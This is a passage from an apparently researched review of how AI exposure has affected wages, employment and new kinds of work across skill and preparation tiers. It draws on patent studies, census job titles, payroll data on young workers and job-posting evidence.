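The largest estimates are for helpers and assistants, the opposite of what we would expect if the gains were at the top. But the evidence for an advantage at the bottom is weak, because after all the adjustments the estimate for helpers is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual significance threshold. Only the difference between the unskilled and skilled levels is significant. The safest conclusion is that exposure to AI did not favour experts.

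Experts' wages grew about 10 percentage points more than helpers' at an average level of AI exposure. This gap existed without any extra exposure, so simply comparing the two groups' pay could make the gap look like an effect of AI.

The link between AI exposure and wage growth varied more clearly with task type than with requirement level. Exposure was associated with 2.7 points of extra wage growth in mainly routine cognitive jobs, such as administration and testing, and about 1.5 points in analytical jobs. The theory behind job polarisation predicts a larger gain in the analytical jobs.

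Wages could also have risen because employers dismissed their weakest workers. Özgul and colleagues therefore checked whether people in exposed occupations were more likely to become unemployed or move to marginal (small, low-paid) jobs. With all the adjustments, the increase was less than 0.01 percentage points, far too small to explain the wage results.

These findings may not carry over to generative AI. Webb's scores are high for German jobs in computing and manufacturing but low for jobs in law and administration, which newer scores rate as highly exposed to chatbots. AI had also only begun to spread among German employers by 2019. The study's findings therefore apply more to engineers and machine operators whose work resembled early AI patents than to lawyers and clerks who now use language models.

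### White-collar losses

Webb's own scores led to a forecast that differs from most of these results. Robot patents mostly describe low-skilled tasks and AI patents high-skilled ones. If each technology replaces workers in the tasks its patents describe, robots should reduce demand for low-skilled workers and AI should shift demand away from high-skilled ones. According to Cao, Webb predicted that AI would narrow the wage gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The European employment data show no shift away from high-skilled workers by 2019. Either AI had not yet spread far enough, or it was helping skilled workers with the tasks in the patents rather than replacing them.

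Some studies found losses in highly educated professions. Bonfiglioli and colleagues cite research by Grennan and Michaely that found negative effects of AI on financial analysts. They also cite Abis and Veldkamp, who estimate that a shift to more data-intensive work reduced labour's share of income in investment management by 5%.

Leonid Kogan and colleagues studied exposure to new technology in general, not only AI, and found that labour-saving technology cuts earnings in both blue-collar and white-collar work. A degree therefore doesn't guarantee protection from technology designed to do the worker's job, and the difference between tiers may depend on which technologies affect them. This fits Marguerit's distinction between automation AI and augmentation AI better than a simple division between high-skilled winners and low-skilled losers.

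A firm-level study by Hampole and colleagues found that employers needed less labour for tasks that AI could do, and exposed white-collar jobs declined relative to other jobs within firms. But firms that adopted AI grew faster, which offset this decline. Losses among exposed workers can therefore not show up in total employment figures.

An invented example shows how growth offsets the loss. The first firm adopts AI and grows, while the second does neither.

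| | Analysts before | Other staff before | Analysts after | Other staff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with AI | 200 | 800 | 214 | 880 |
| Firm without AI | 50 | 950 | 50 | 950 |
| Both firms | 250 | 1,750 | 264 | 1,830 |

In the first firm, the number of analysts rises by 7% and the number of other staff by 10%, so analysts decline by about 3% relative to other staff. Across both firms, however, analysts' share of jobs rises from 12.5% to 12.6%, because the firm with more analysts has grown. A study of firms would therefore find falling relative demand for analysts, even though a study of occupations would find a small gain. The first firm's growth would offset less of this relative decline if it had come from taking customers from the second firm, which might then have cut staff.

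### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they answer different questions. The table sets out what each one compared.

| Study | Measure of AI | Unit compared | Definition of skill | Result for high-skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Growth in AI jobs | Local areas | Workers' education; occupation's pay | Job gains in the top tenth by pay; none for graduates overall |
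| Cao | Advertisements asking for AI skills | Occupations within states | Main type of task | Largest gains where jobs require AI skills |
| Albanesi and colleagues | Overlap with patents or AI progress | Occupations within sectors | Workers' education | Larger share of employment |
| Özgul and colleagues | Overlap with patents | Individual workers | Job's requirement level | No extra wage gain |
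| Hampole and colleagues | AI use and task exposure | Firms and their occupations | Pay | Relative losses within firms, offset by firms' growth |

How a study measures AI determines whose jobs it links to the technology. Measures based on AI jobs and job postings show where employers are investing in AI, which can affect any worker nearby. Measures based on patents or ability scores identify workers whose own tasks resemble what AI does. Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggest that studies using ability scores find no overall job losses because the scores identify occupations where AI is likely to be used, and AI does not always compete with workers in those occupations.

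Regional comparisons also include effects that spread from one employer to another. In Bonfiglioli and colleagues' data, AI adoption outside manufacturing accounts for the overall job loss, yet about 45% of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Displaced office workers may have spent less, or service firms may have bought less from local factories. A comparison of occupations would not attribute these manufacturing losses to AI if the factory workers' own exposure was low.

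Studies of employment shares cannot show whether the total number of jobs rose or fell. Suppose a country has 300 exposed professional jobs and 700 other jobs, and AI reduces these to 290 and 610. The professionals' share rises from 30% to 32% although their number has fallen. Albanesi and colleagues make the same point when they compare their results with US results. Educated Europeans' share of employment could grow even if employment fell in every tier.

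Wages and employment may also move separately. German employers could have raised pay in exposed occupations without hiring more workers for them, and European employers could have hired more professionals without raising their relative pay. The European survey records only which tenth of the national pay distribution a worker falls in, which is too coarse to detect a rise of one or two per cent. Such a rise can be detected in German wage records, so the studies' different wage results do not necessarily contradict each other.

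The definition of skill can change the result even within one dataset. In the American regions, the gain is 1.04% of the population for the top tenth of occupations by pay, 0.62% for the top fifth, 0.33% for the top two fifths, and close to zero for everyone with a bachelor's degree. None of the studies in the table groups occupations by job zone, so none directly measures the gap between preparation tiers.

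## Job titles as evidence: which tiers gain new work

None of those studies shows whether people in a growing occupation are doing more of the same work or something new. Lists of job titles can show this, at least roughly, because a specialty that employs enough people usually gets its own title.

### How a new title gets counted

The census and its yearly companion, the American Community Survey, ask Americans to describe their jobs in their own words. Census Bureau staff assign each answer to an occupation using an index of about 35,000 titles. When they repeatedly see a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. For *New Frontiers*, the researchers compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018, using software to pair similar titles and checking the results by hand.

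A job title counted as new if it added a specialised task, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement. "Solar photovoltaic electrician", which entered the index in 2018, counts because solar installations require distinct electrical skills. "Software applications developer" does not, because the index already contained "software developer". Some new titles have little to do with technology, such as "conference planner" (1990). Others are for old jobs that had become common enough to list, such as "sommelier" (2010).

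The index does not record how many people hold each title. The researchers therefore assumed that workers are spread evenly across an occupation's titles, so if 10 of its 200 titles are new, 5% of its workers count as doing new work. On that assumption, titles added since 1940 accounted for 74% of professional employment in 2018 and 46% of production employment.

### Which inventions lead to new titles

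*New Frontiers* links patents to occupations by comparing their wording. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting the work of nail technicians because it improves what they sell. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automating the work of mail handlers. The same patent can do both, as with one for storing confidential information that augments the work of computer scientists and automates that of billing clerks.

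Among occupations in the same broad group and decade, those with 10% more augmenting patents gained about 2% more new job titles. Automating patents had almost no relationship with new titles once the researchers controlled for augmenting ones. The paper's abstract states that automation slows the emergence of new work, but the evidence for this is weaker. Between 1980 and 2018, occupations with 10% more automating patents gained about 1.3% fewer new titles. The difference shrinks to about 0.5%, and is no longer statistically significant, when only occupations in the same broad group are compared.

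Matching patents to job titles can be circular, because a new title such as "wind turbine technician" could itself create the link to wind-turbine patents. The researchers got similar results when they removed new titles before matching. Using earlier breakthrough patents as an instrument, they concluded that augmenting inventions cause new work and automating ones do not.

The link between augmentation and new work has weakened. Before 1980, a 10% increase in augmenting patents was associated with about 2.6% more new job titles, compared with about 1.4% since then. *The race between automation and new work*, a plain-language summary by the same economists in Microeconomic Insights, adds that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while the boost from augmentation has not grown. It tentatively suggests that automation may be outpacing augmentation.

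Customer demand also affects how quickly new job titles appear. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it affected, while demographic changes that raised demand for an occupation's services sped up their arrival. Demand therefore helps explain why low-paid personal services gained new kinds of work even though few augmenting inventions concerned them.

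### Who does the new work

After 1980, new work shifted away from middle-paid jobs. Among graduates, new professional work made up for the whole decline in new middle-paid work. People with no more than a high school education saw a modest increase in new professional work, but most of the replacement was in low-paid personal and health services.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, matched the job descriptions that some 18 million people wrote on the American Community Survey between 2011 and 2023 to the closest titles in the index. This improved on the older method, which assumed that workers were spread evenly across titles. They found 18.3% of workers in titles added since 1970, whereas the older method would have given 33%. The table shows nine of their twelve occupation groups, from lower to higher average pay.

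| Occupation group | Share of all jobs | Share of all new work | Group's workers in new titles | Group's workers in technology-linked new titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health services | 3.3% | 9.6% | 53.7% | 1.6% |
| Personal services | 8.0% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Construction | 6.1% | 5.4% | 16.0% | 9.8% |
| Transportation | 5.9% | 2.3% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Production | 7.6% | 6.1% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
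| Clerical and administrative | 13.9% | 11.7% | 15.4% | 3.7% |
| Technicians | 5.7% | 12.3% | 39.4% | 25.1% |
| Professionals | 22.8% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 7.8% |
| Managers | 15.6% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 2.7% |

Professionals and managers do about 41% of all new work and hold 38% of all jobs. A professional is no more likely to do new work than the average worker. The high tier's large share of new work therefore comes mostly from its size, although earlier waves of new work may have helped it grow. Technicians and low-paid health service workers have a far larger share of new work than of all jobs.

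These groups are not job zones. Health services probably fall mostly in the lower zones, since they are the second-lowest-paid of the twelve groups. Technicians are harder to place because the name suggests a two-year qualification, which would mean Zone 3, but they are the third-best-paid group.

The pattern is clearer when workers are sorted by their own education. People with a bachelor's degree were 5.2 percentage points more likely to be in new work than high school graduates of the same age, gender and race. The difference was 4.1 points for people with some college but no bachelor's degree, so finishing the degree added little. Much of the graduates' advantage comes from the occupations they enter. Within the same detailed occupation, industry and county, the difference shrinks to 1.6 points for a bachelor's degree and 1.2 for some college, though it remains 2.9 for an advanced degree.

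### What new work pays

People in new work earned about 17% more on average than people in older kinds of work, mostly because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among workers with similar characteristics in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium was about 1.8%, or roughly $900 a year on a $50,000 salary.

Autor and colleagues attribute the premium to scarce expertise. When a specialty is new, few people have learned it, so employers have to pay more, and the premium shrinks as more people learn it. If so, the newest titles should pay the most, and titles tied to a new technology should pay more than those that reflect changing tastes. The table shows the premium over work that already existed in 1970, after the same adjustments.

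| Title added to the index | All new work | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | +0.2% | −1.3% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +3.9% | +0.9% |
| 2000–2018 | +4.7% | +9.1% | +3.0% |

Both predictions hold, but because all these wages come from 2011–2023, the table cannot show whether the titles of the 1970s once paid a premium and lost it, or never had one. Autor and colleagues favour the first explanation because the same decline appears in both kinds of new work.

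New work may also attract people who would have earned more anyway. To test this, they followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Those who had been in new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar workers, whatever work they were doing by then. Adjusting for 1940 pay as well reduces the difference to 0.7%, which is significant only at the 10% level, so selection may account for part of the premium.

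The adjusted figures are the right test of the expertise theory, but they understate the effect of new work on the gap between tiers because they remove differences between occupations. Without adjustment, jobs with technology-linked titles added since 2000 pay about twice as much as older work, and jobs with other new titles pay about 10% less. New work has therefore added both well-paid technical jobs and badly paid service jobs.

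Graduates' advantage may be largest while a technology is new. A study by Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo, summarised in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), traced 6,259 technologies through patents and job advertisements. When a technology first appears, 57% of the jobs associated with it require a degree, compared with 34% eighty years later. In their model, graduates learn new technologies faster, so their relative pay rises when inventions arrive more quickly. If AI speeds up invention, this mechanism would favour high-preparation occupations at first. Schmidt and colleagues predict the opposite, based on AI's effect on existing tasks.

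### The case for new tasks

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish five types of technology and argue that only the type that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. Most of their examples concern electricians, who train through apprenticeships or vocational courses and do not need a degree:

- An electric cable stripper makes electricians faster at a task they already do, but may raise or lower their pay.
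- A lighter, faster cable stripper improves the machine instead of the worker, with the same uncertain effect on pay.
- A robot that installs cable makes the electrician's knowledge of cabling less valuable.
- Ethernet, fibre optics and lighting that responds to people in a room require new kinds of cabling, which electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain.

The remaining type lets less expert workers do experts' tasks, with mixed effects like those of the AI assistant for aircraft mechanics.

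Acemoglu and colleagues also imagine an AI tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The United States has 161,000 aircraft mechanics, with median pay of $79,000, and most qualify through military service or a vocational programme. Because hardly anyone maintains spacecraft yet, mechanics who moved into the work would not displace other workers. A different tool might guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, and airlines would then have no reason to pay for a trained mechanic.

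"Unambiguously" is too strong for most technologies. The patent for storing confidential information created work for computer scientists and threatened the work of billing clerks, so one technology can add tasks in the high tier and remove them from lower tiers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that real technologies usually combine several types, so their claim is safest when applied only to the creation of new tasks. Even then, the new tasks may pay little, as Amazon's warehouse jobs did.

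The economist Joshua Gans shares the paper's aim of more equal incomes but doubts that the paper makes clear what pro-worker AI is (*wtf is pro worker ai*). The definition is hard to apply in practice because a developer can rarely know in advance whether employers will use a repair assistant to extend mechanics' work or to hire people with less training.

### New work from generative AI

The census index ends in 2018, so neither census-title study can detect titles that generative AI created. More recent evidence comes mainly from job advertisements and LinkedIn. It shows fast growth in some AI jobs but gives little information on how new work is divided among preparation tiers.

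The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) cites a LinkedIn count of 1.3 million new roles, such as AI engineer and data annotator, and more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* reports 639,000 AI-related job postings in the United States between 2023 and 2025. These figures are not broken down by tier, and a posting may not lead to a hire.

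The roles vary widely in pay. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), median listed pay is $51,000 for data annotators, who label examples for AI systems to learn from, and $223,000 for "members of technical staff", who do research and engineering, often at AI companies. So generative AI has also increased demand for some modestly paid work. But pay is only a rough guide to preparation, and some annotation jobs may require specialist knowledge.

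Some of the fastest-growing titles have existed for years. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, from a company that sells job-market data, counts more than 5,000 postings for "forward-deployed engineers", who fit AI into a client's operations, up from about 300 a year earlier. The software company Palantir created the role in the mid-2000s. PYMNTS considers AI safety, evaluation and model governance to be new occupations, because generative AI created the problems they deal with. Prompt engineering was once considered a profession but is now one skill within broader jobs.

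Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, come closest to a comparison by tier. They looked for new skills in American job advertisements from 2010 to 2024, counting a skill as new if less than 1% of the postings that mention it date from 2010 or 2011. This definition includes "ChatGPT" but not "Microsoft Office". By 2024, about one posting in ten listed at least one new skill.

In 53 million job postings from 2020 to 2024, managerial and professional jobs that listed new skills offered about 6% more pay than similar jobs that did not, while clerical and elementary jobs that listed them offered only about 2% more. Skills for building AI tools carried a premium of about 9%, and skills for using them about 4%. The new requirements in elementary jobs included Google Drive and specialised certificates, but few AI skills. So far, the higher pay for new AI skills seems to go mainly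 to the high tier. But the sample includes only two years after ChatGPT's release, many of the new skills have nothing to do with generative AI, and a new skill requirement in an existing job does not necessarily mean that the job involves a new task.

This new work is still a small part of the labour market. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) finds that 2.8% of American job postings required AI skills in 2025. The share of new work is smaller, because the 2.8% would include an existing kind of job, such as an accountant's, that asks for experience with an AI tool.

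### What titles miss

Koll and colleagues' results also show that a job title can mean little by itself. Postings with a new title but no new skills paid 0.3% less than comparable ones. Those with new skills under an old title paid 2.2% more, and those with both a new title and new skills paid about 3.6% more. Employers may also change the work but keep the old title.

The census figures offer only limited evidence that high-preparation occupations seem to gain more new work simply because they attract more titles. About 33% of professional titles and 30% of managerial titles date from after 1970, close to the average of 33%. Counting titles overstates new work most in sales, where 45% of titles are new but only 7% of workers hold one. It understates new work in low-paid health services, where 43% of titles are new but 54% of workers hold one.

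Counting workers directly still leaves some bias, because it uses the same index. A professional may describe a job precisely, while a cleaner who has learned to operate cleaning robots may just write "cleaner". Autor and colleagues' method would classify the cleaner's job as old work. If people in the low tier describe their jobs less precisely, their new work is harder to detect. Marguerit's count of new O\*NET titles could miss the same kind of change.

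The index also rarely drops titles, so it records new work but not work that has disappeared. If an occupation gained ten specialties and lost twenty, the researchers would see only the gain.

Finally, the census index, like O\*NET, can lag behind the labour market. The Census Bureau added few titles in 1990 and 2010, probably because of its own priorities, so new kinds of work may have appeared in those decades without entering the index. US statistical agencies did not recognise data scientists as an occupation until 2018, ten years after the title appeared. At that pace, a job that first appeared in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, would enter official statistics around 2033.

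## Payroll, job-posting and official data since ChatGPT

Payroll records can show a change within months, while official lists of job titles take years to register one. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. Its latest revision, from August 2026, covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

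### Young workers in exposed occupations

The study divides occupations into five groups by the exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Almost half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of the young workers in the most exposed groups lost their jobs.

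Experienced workers have no comparable shortfall. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Young workers are also too few to change total employment much. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month, shows that workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022, and that a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those workers equals less than 1% of all jobs in the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

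The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs in both exposed and other occupations, but employers have cut their hiring of young people more in exposed ones. A possible exception comes from research on unemployment claims in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

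Employment growth also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations give each occupation a score for automation and another for augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation. This relationship weakens steadily with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Augmentation has no significant relationship with young workers' employment, but in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on it, employment growth was 2.4 percentage points higher for people aged 41 to 49 and 1.5 points higher for those over 50.

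The most automated occupations span more than one tier. In usage data from September 2025 to April 2026, customer service representatives (Zone 1-2) and accountants (Zone 4) are both in the group with the most automation. An occupation's classification can also change quickly. Supervisors of office staff were among the examples of heavy automation in early 2025, but among those of heavy augmentation in the later data.

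### Which job zones the losses are in

The payroll study names the largest occupations in each exposure group but does not use job zones. The table lists some of these occupations with their O\*NET zones.

| Job zone | In the two most exposed groups | In the three less exposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | Customer service representatives, bank tellers | Dishwashers, security guards |
| 3 | Electronics engineering technicians | Electricians, medical assistants |
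| 4 | Software developers, accountants | Elementary school teachers |
| 5 | Lawyers | Physical therapists |

Employment has followed exposure to AI more closely than preparation, and every zone includes both more and less exposed occupations. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment has fallen substantially among the youngest software developers (Zone 4) and customer service representatives (Zone 1-2), but has grown among older workers in both occupations. Stock clerks and home health aides are also in Zone 1-2 but are much less exposed to AI. Employment trends for stock clerks differ little by age, and employment of home health aides has grown most among the youngest workers.

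The study's closest comparison to preparation tiers is a split by education. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a college degree, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones. A similar difference appears among workers up to age 30, so a few years' experience seems to protect people less in these occupations. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, young workers' employment declined overall, and exposure made less difference.

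Entry-level losses have therefore occurred in both high- and low-preparation occupations. Young people did badly even in some degree-level occupations with less exposure to AI, which suggests that AI is not the only cause. But the evidence for degree-level occupations is limited because none of them is in the least exposed fifth. The comparison is therefore only between moderately and highly exposed jobs, so a smaller difference is unsurprising.

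Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. A new lawyer knows the rules of contract law, for example, while an experienced one also knows which clauses a particular client will fight over. They measure codified knowledge mainly by the education an occupation requires, and tacit knowledge mainly by the required experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

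This matters for job zones because they combine schooling and experience in a single rating, weighted mostly towards schooling. If AI affects the two in opposite ways, the average for a zone could change little while beginners lose and experienced workers gain. The evidence is stronger for tacit knowledge than for codified knowledge. Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, tacit knowledge is still related to older workers' employment, but the relationship between codified knowledge and young workers' employment is no longer significant.

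### Do official surveys show the same decline?

ADP's payroll sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare it with the American Community Survey. In the ADP records, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

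The survey and the ADP records agree on professional, information and financial services, where both show a difference of more than 20 points. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing about 25 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while the ADP records show it growing 7 points less. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain some of the disagreement. The decline is therefore better established for private office employers than for the economy as a whole.

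Official employer records also show a decline in young workers' employment in industries exposed to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the 20% of industries most exposed to AI with other private industries in 21 states. By the end of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 24 was about 13% lower than in 2021–2022 in the exposed industries and about 9% higher in the others. Subtracting the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44 leaves a relative decline of about 16% for young workers.

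Evidence from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, is weaker. Using national totals up to September 2026, Meng and Chen find a relative decline of about 12%, although the number of young people in exposed occupations barely changed. When they give equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the decline is only about 2% and could easily be due to chance.

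### Unemployment and what small effects can hide

Massenkoff and McCrory's 2026 study for Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in occupations with high observed exposure to AI, but it did find signs that fewer people without a job were being hired into them. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, repeated the unemployment comparison. They estimate that unemployment rose by 0.21 percentage points more in exposed occupations than in others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.58.

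Hiring in an occupation can slow while its unemployment rate holds steady. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Some graduates also stay in education or take a job in a café rather than become unemployed. An occupation's unemployment rate therefore measures layoffs better than it measures jobs that employers never filled.

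A result close to zero may also mean only that the data are imprecise. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of all their working hours. Even if employers had cut jobs to match every hour saved, employment would have fallen only slightly. In one of Meng and Chen's main comparisons, the fall would be about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent using AI. The data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.39%, so they cannot rule out one of that size. The absence of a clear effect in household surveys is therefore weak evidence that AI has replaced nobody.

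### Programmers and developers

An effect is easier to detect in the most exposed occupations. In *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane and Soto (2026) use the Current Population Survey to follow occupations in which programming is an important skill. The largest of these, software developers, is in Zone 4.

About 40% of these workers are in one industry, computer systems design and related services, so a slump there could look like an effect of AI on coders. Crane and Soto therefore calculate how employment of coders would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. If an industry cuts its total staff by 5% and its coders by 8%, they attribute 5 points of the decline in coders to the industry and the other 3 to something specific to coders.

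With this adjustment, employment of coders has still grown since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. This fits the payroll data, in which employment fell among the youngest developers and rose among older ones. A study that looked only for falling employment would miss this slowdown in a high-preparation occupation. Crane and Soto caution that some coders may find good jobs in other occupations, and that their method cannot capture any jobs AI creates elsewhere in the economy.

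### Studies that find growth

Two studies find that employment grew in the occupations or industries most exposed to AI. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares American occupations in 2019 and 2024. It uses both Frey and Osborne's older estimates of which jobs computers could take over and newer scores based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot. Employment and wages both rose in occupations with high Copilot scores. Employment did worse in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high or moderate risk than in those they rated as low risk.

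The Chicago results compare 2019 with 2024, a period that includes three years before ChatGPT and the pandemic, which hit restaurants and hotels much harder than offices. Frey and Osborne's risk scores are highest in low-paid occupations, so the results could suggest that low-preparation jobs lost ground, as the older forecasts implied, but such losses are hard to attribute to AI. The results also combine workers of all ages, and older workers' gains can outweigh younger workers' losses, so the growth in occupations where people use Copilot does not contradict the payroll evidence.

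Makridis and Johnston describe the second study in the online magazine *ProMarket*. They use official data from 2017 to 2024 covering more than 95% of American employers, and compare industries within states by the mix of occupations each had before the pandemic. For example, Texas oil companies employ a different share of programmers than Oklahoma's, so their exposure to AI differs. By 2024, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure had raised output by about 10% and employment by 3.9%.

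Exposure to AI that needs a human collaborator raised employment by about 4% and accounted for all of the employment gains. Exposure to AI that can work alone had no significant effect on employment, though it slightly reduced total wages. Makridis and Johnston point out that an industry can grow even if large firms cut jobs in some occupations, because new firms open and workers move into other roles. The payroll study's main sample leaves out firms that opened after January 2021, so it would miss many of these new jobs.

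Some of the gains that Makridis and Johnston report may reflect the pandemic boom in industries whose staff could work from home, rather than AI. The gains began in 2021, during that boom, though Makridis and Johnston attribute them to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot. The payroll data show that exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, before most employers had generative AI. The study also stops in 2024, and the gap in young workers' employment has continued to widen since.

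### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and the nonprofit RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown attribute the gap to employers not hiring people rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

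RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that the group was starting with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The estimate may still be right, but any count of missing jobs depends on the trend its researchers choose for comparison.

An earlier estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on the growth trend it assumes. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, assumes that employment in a group of white-collar industries would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019. Actual employment is about 3 million, or 8%, below that path. By a rough calculation, assuming growth of 1.4% a year after 2019 would reduce the shortfall to about 1.7 million.

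Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these industries fell in absolute terms, by 1.9% between its peak in November 2022 and early 2026, while their output continued to grow. Weak demand is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so it cannot have caused the initial downturn. Firms that had overhired during the pandemic could also have produced more with fewer staff.

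The missing jobs also can't be assigned to one preparation tier. White-collar work includes bank tellers and customer service representatives in Zones 1-2, technicians and some clerical staff in Zone 3, software developers and accountants in Zone 4, and lawyers in Zone 5. Industry totals also include people who don't work in offices, such as a bank's security guards. A shortfall of 1.5 million could be mostly clerical jobs, mostly graduate jobs, or a mix of both. Settling this would require a separate trend for each tier, and each tier's result would depend on the trend chosen.

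### Job postings

Job advertisements show what employers want before they hire. In *Displacement or Complementarity?* (2025), Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School and two co-authors sort occupations by whether generative AI could automate or augment their tasks. After ChatGPT's release, American employers posted fewer jobs in automation-prone occupations and more in augmentation-prone ones.

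The payroll study finds the same contrast for young workers in a different kind of data. The contrast supports the idea that the type of AI use matters, but it would support the claim about tiers only if most automation-prone jobs were in the lower zones.

Postings have also become a less reliable guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Emma Wiles and John Horton, which suggests that AI can lead employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. If an AI tool writes the advertisement, a manager who is unsure about hiring can post it with little effort. An increase in postings for augmentation-prone jobs may therefore overstate the increase in hiring, while a fall in postings for automation-prone jobs is harder to explain this way.

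### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

Factors other than AI could also have reduced hiring of young office workers. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it easier to move jobs abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test some of these explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in other respects. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The figures come from firms with continuous records since 2018.

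| Occupations made comparable in | Difference in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of postings that offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference. Builders are among the workers most sensitive to borrowing costs, and AI can do little of their work. But the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies that relied on cheap finance. According to Meng and Chen, Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau analysed official data and attributed up to a quarter of a 12.4% decline in young workers' employment to monetary policy.

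Over-hiring by technology companies is also a poor explanation for the whole pattern. In a larger sample of firms with records since 2021, the difference is 19.3 points, compared with 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 points without technology firms. These results also count against another possible cause, a 2022 change in American tax law that stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately.

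The evidence on outsourcing is less direct. Jobs that can be done from home are easier to move abroad. But young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that usually require people to be on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so outsourcing is unlikely to be the only cause. Using online career profiles and job postings, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that the link between AI exposure and hiring becomes much weaker once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and still found a link. The results probably differ because the two teams used different data or defined junior workers differently.

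Education is the only factor in the table that greatly reduces the difference, and the one most closely related to job zones, so comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates is roughly the same as comparing occupations with similar preparation. About half of the original difference is between occupations that employ many graduates and those that employ few. The rest is between more and less exposed occupations with similar shares of graduates, and it is only marginally significant.

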